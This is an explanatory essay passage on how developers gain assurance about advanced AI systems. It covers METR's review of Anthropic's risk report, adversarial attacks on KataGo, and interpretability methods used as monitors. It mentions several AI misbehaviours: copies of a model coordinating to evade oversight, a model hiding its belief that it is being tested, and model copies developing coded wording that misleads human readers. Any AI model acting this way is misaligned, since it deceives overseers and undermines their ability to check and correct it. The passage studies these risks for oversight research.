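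Binder and colleagues found that models that had improved at predicting their own answers did not become better at coordinating with copies of themselves. This could be reassuring, because the researchers worry that AI systems able to coordinate without communicating could evade human oversight. But developers also can't infer that a system with one of these abilities has the other.

### From competence to trust

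A system with an excellent record can still make serious errors. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mostly by leading it to misjudge whether a ring-shaped group of stones was safe. Human players could learn the method and use it without a computer. The rules of Go determine which groups are safe, so KataGo was overconfident about a logical fact. Even many wins against champions would not have revealed this error, because champions do not play that way.

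People can have good grounds for trusting a result they do not understand. Alpöge tried to turn the Riemann proof into readable mathematics, but gave it up as an "unreadable travesty of slop" after more than 250,000 pages, as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Mathematicians can still accept the theorem because several independent programs checked every step, and an error would have had to get past all of them. Nobody has a similar test for the claim that an AI will not deceive its overseers, partly because nobody has stated that claim precisely enough for a program to check it.

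Developers therefore argue for safety from many kinds of incomplete evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low, based partly on experience with earlier models and partly on tests and monitoring of current ones. It acknowledges that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is useful only to readers who already have some reason to trust Claude.

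METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

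The review was fairly brief, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing.

An assurance that relies on a system's limited ability no longer holds once the system gains that ability, and people have been poor at predicting when that will happen. According to Williams, skilled forecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Yudkowsky called the proof the result that people had named in advance as an "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". In his view, AI's progress in mathematics makes the lack of understanding more urgent.

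More access does not always resolve uncertainty. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative, so outsiders can't judge it. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The assessment was not about alignment, but an overseer who inspects a system's reasoning may have the same trouble interpreting what they see.

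The most promising new evidence comes from studying models' internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate that activity into ordinary language. One copy of the model turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve information about what the model was computing.

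Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Overseers need to know about such cases when they interpret test results. However, the training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the two copies could in principle settle on wording that works as a code between them and misleads human readers. The researchers therefore confirmed their findings with other methods.

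In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-standing goal of fully explaining how neural networks work. It now focuses on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A full explanation had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was working well enough for Anthropic to base some of its monitors on it. The need for such tools had also grown, because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. At Google DeepMind, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

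Some researchers think the more ambitious goal may be achievable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. From preliminary studies of one 32-billion-parameter language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the units examined have one main function and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

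Both estimates could be reasonable, because they measure different things. An observer can know what each part of a network responds to without knowing what the whole network will do, as Soares and Fallenstein's example of the box and the blueprint illustrates.

Sceptics can fairly say that developers are getting useful assurance without a theory of logical uncertainty. Monitors and independent reviews have exposed real problems, and none of them depended on logical induction or a solution to the five-and-ten problem. Researchers can compare these tools by how often they catch planted faults, and can improve them without first agreeing on what ideal reasoning is.

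For the theorists, the same events show developers relying on systems whose reasoning they can't yet predict. METR's relative confidence came mostly from what the models were unable to do, and Anthropic has aimed for something more achievable than complete understanding. Even complete understanding of a network would not fully answer the theorists' question. If a tool correctly reported that a model was 95% sure a plan was safe, overseers would still need a reason to believe that such estimates are right for plans of that kind, and for plans humans can't check, there may be no track record to consult. Logical induction would not give them that reason either, because it guarantees nothing about a reasoner's estimate on any particular day.
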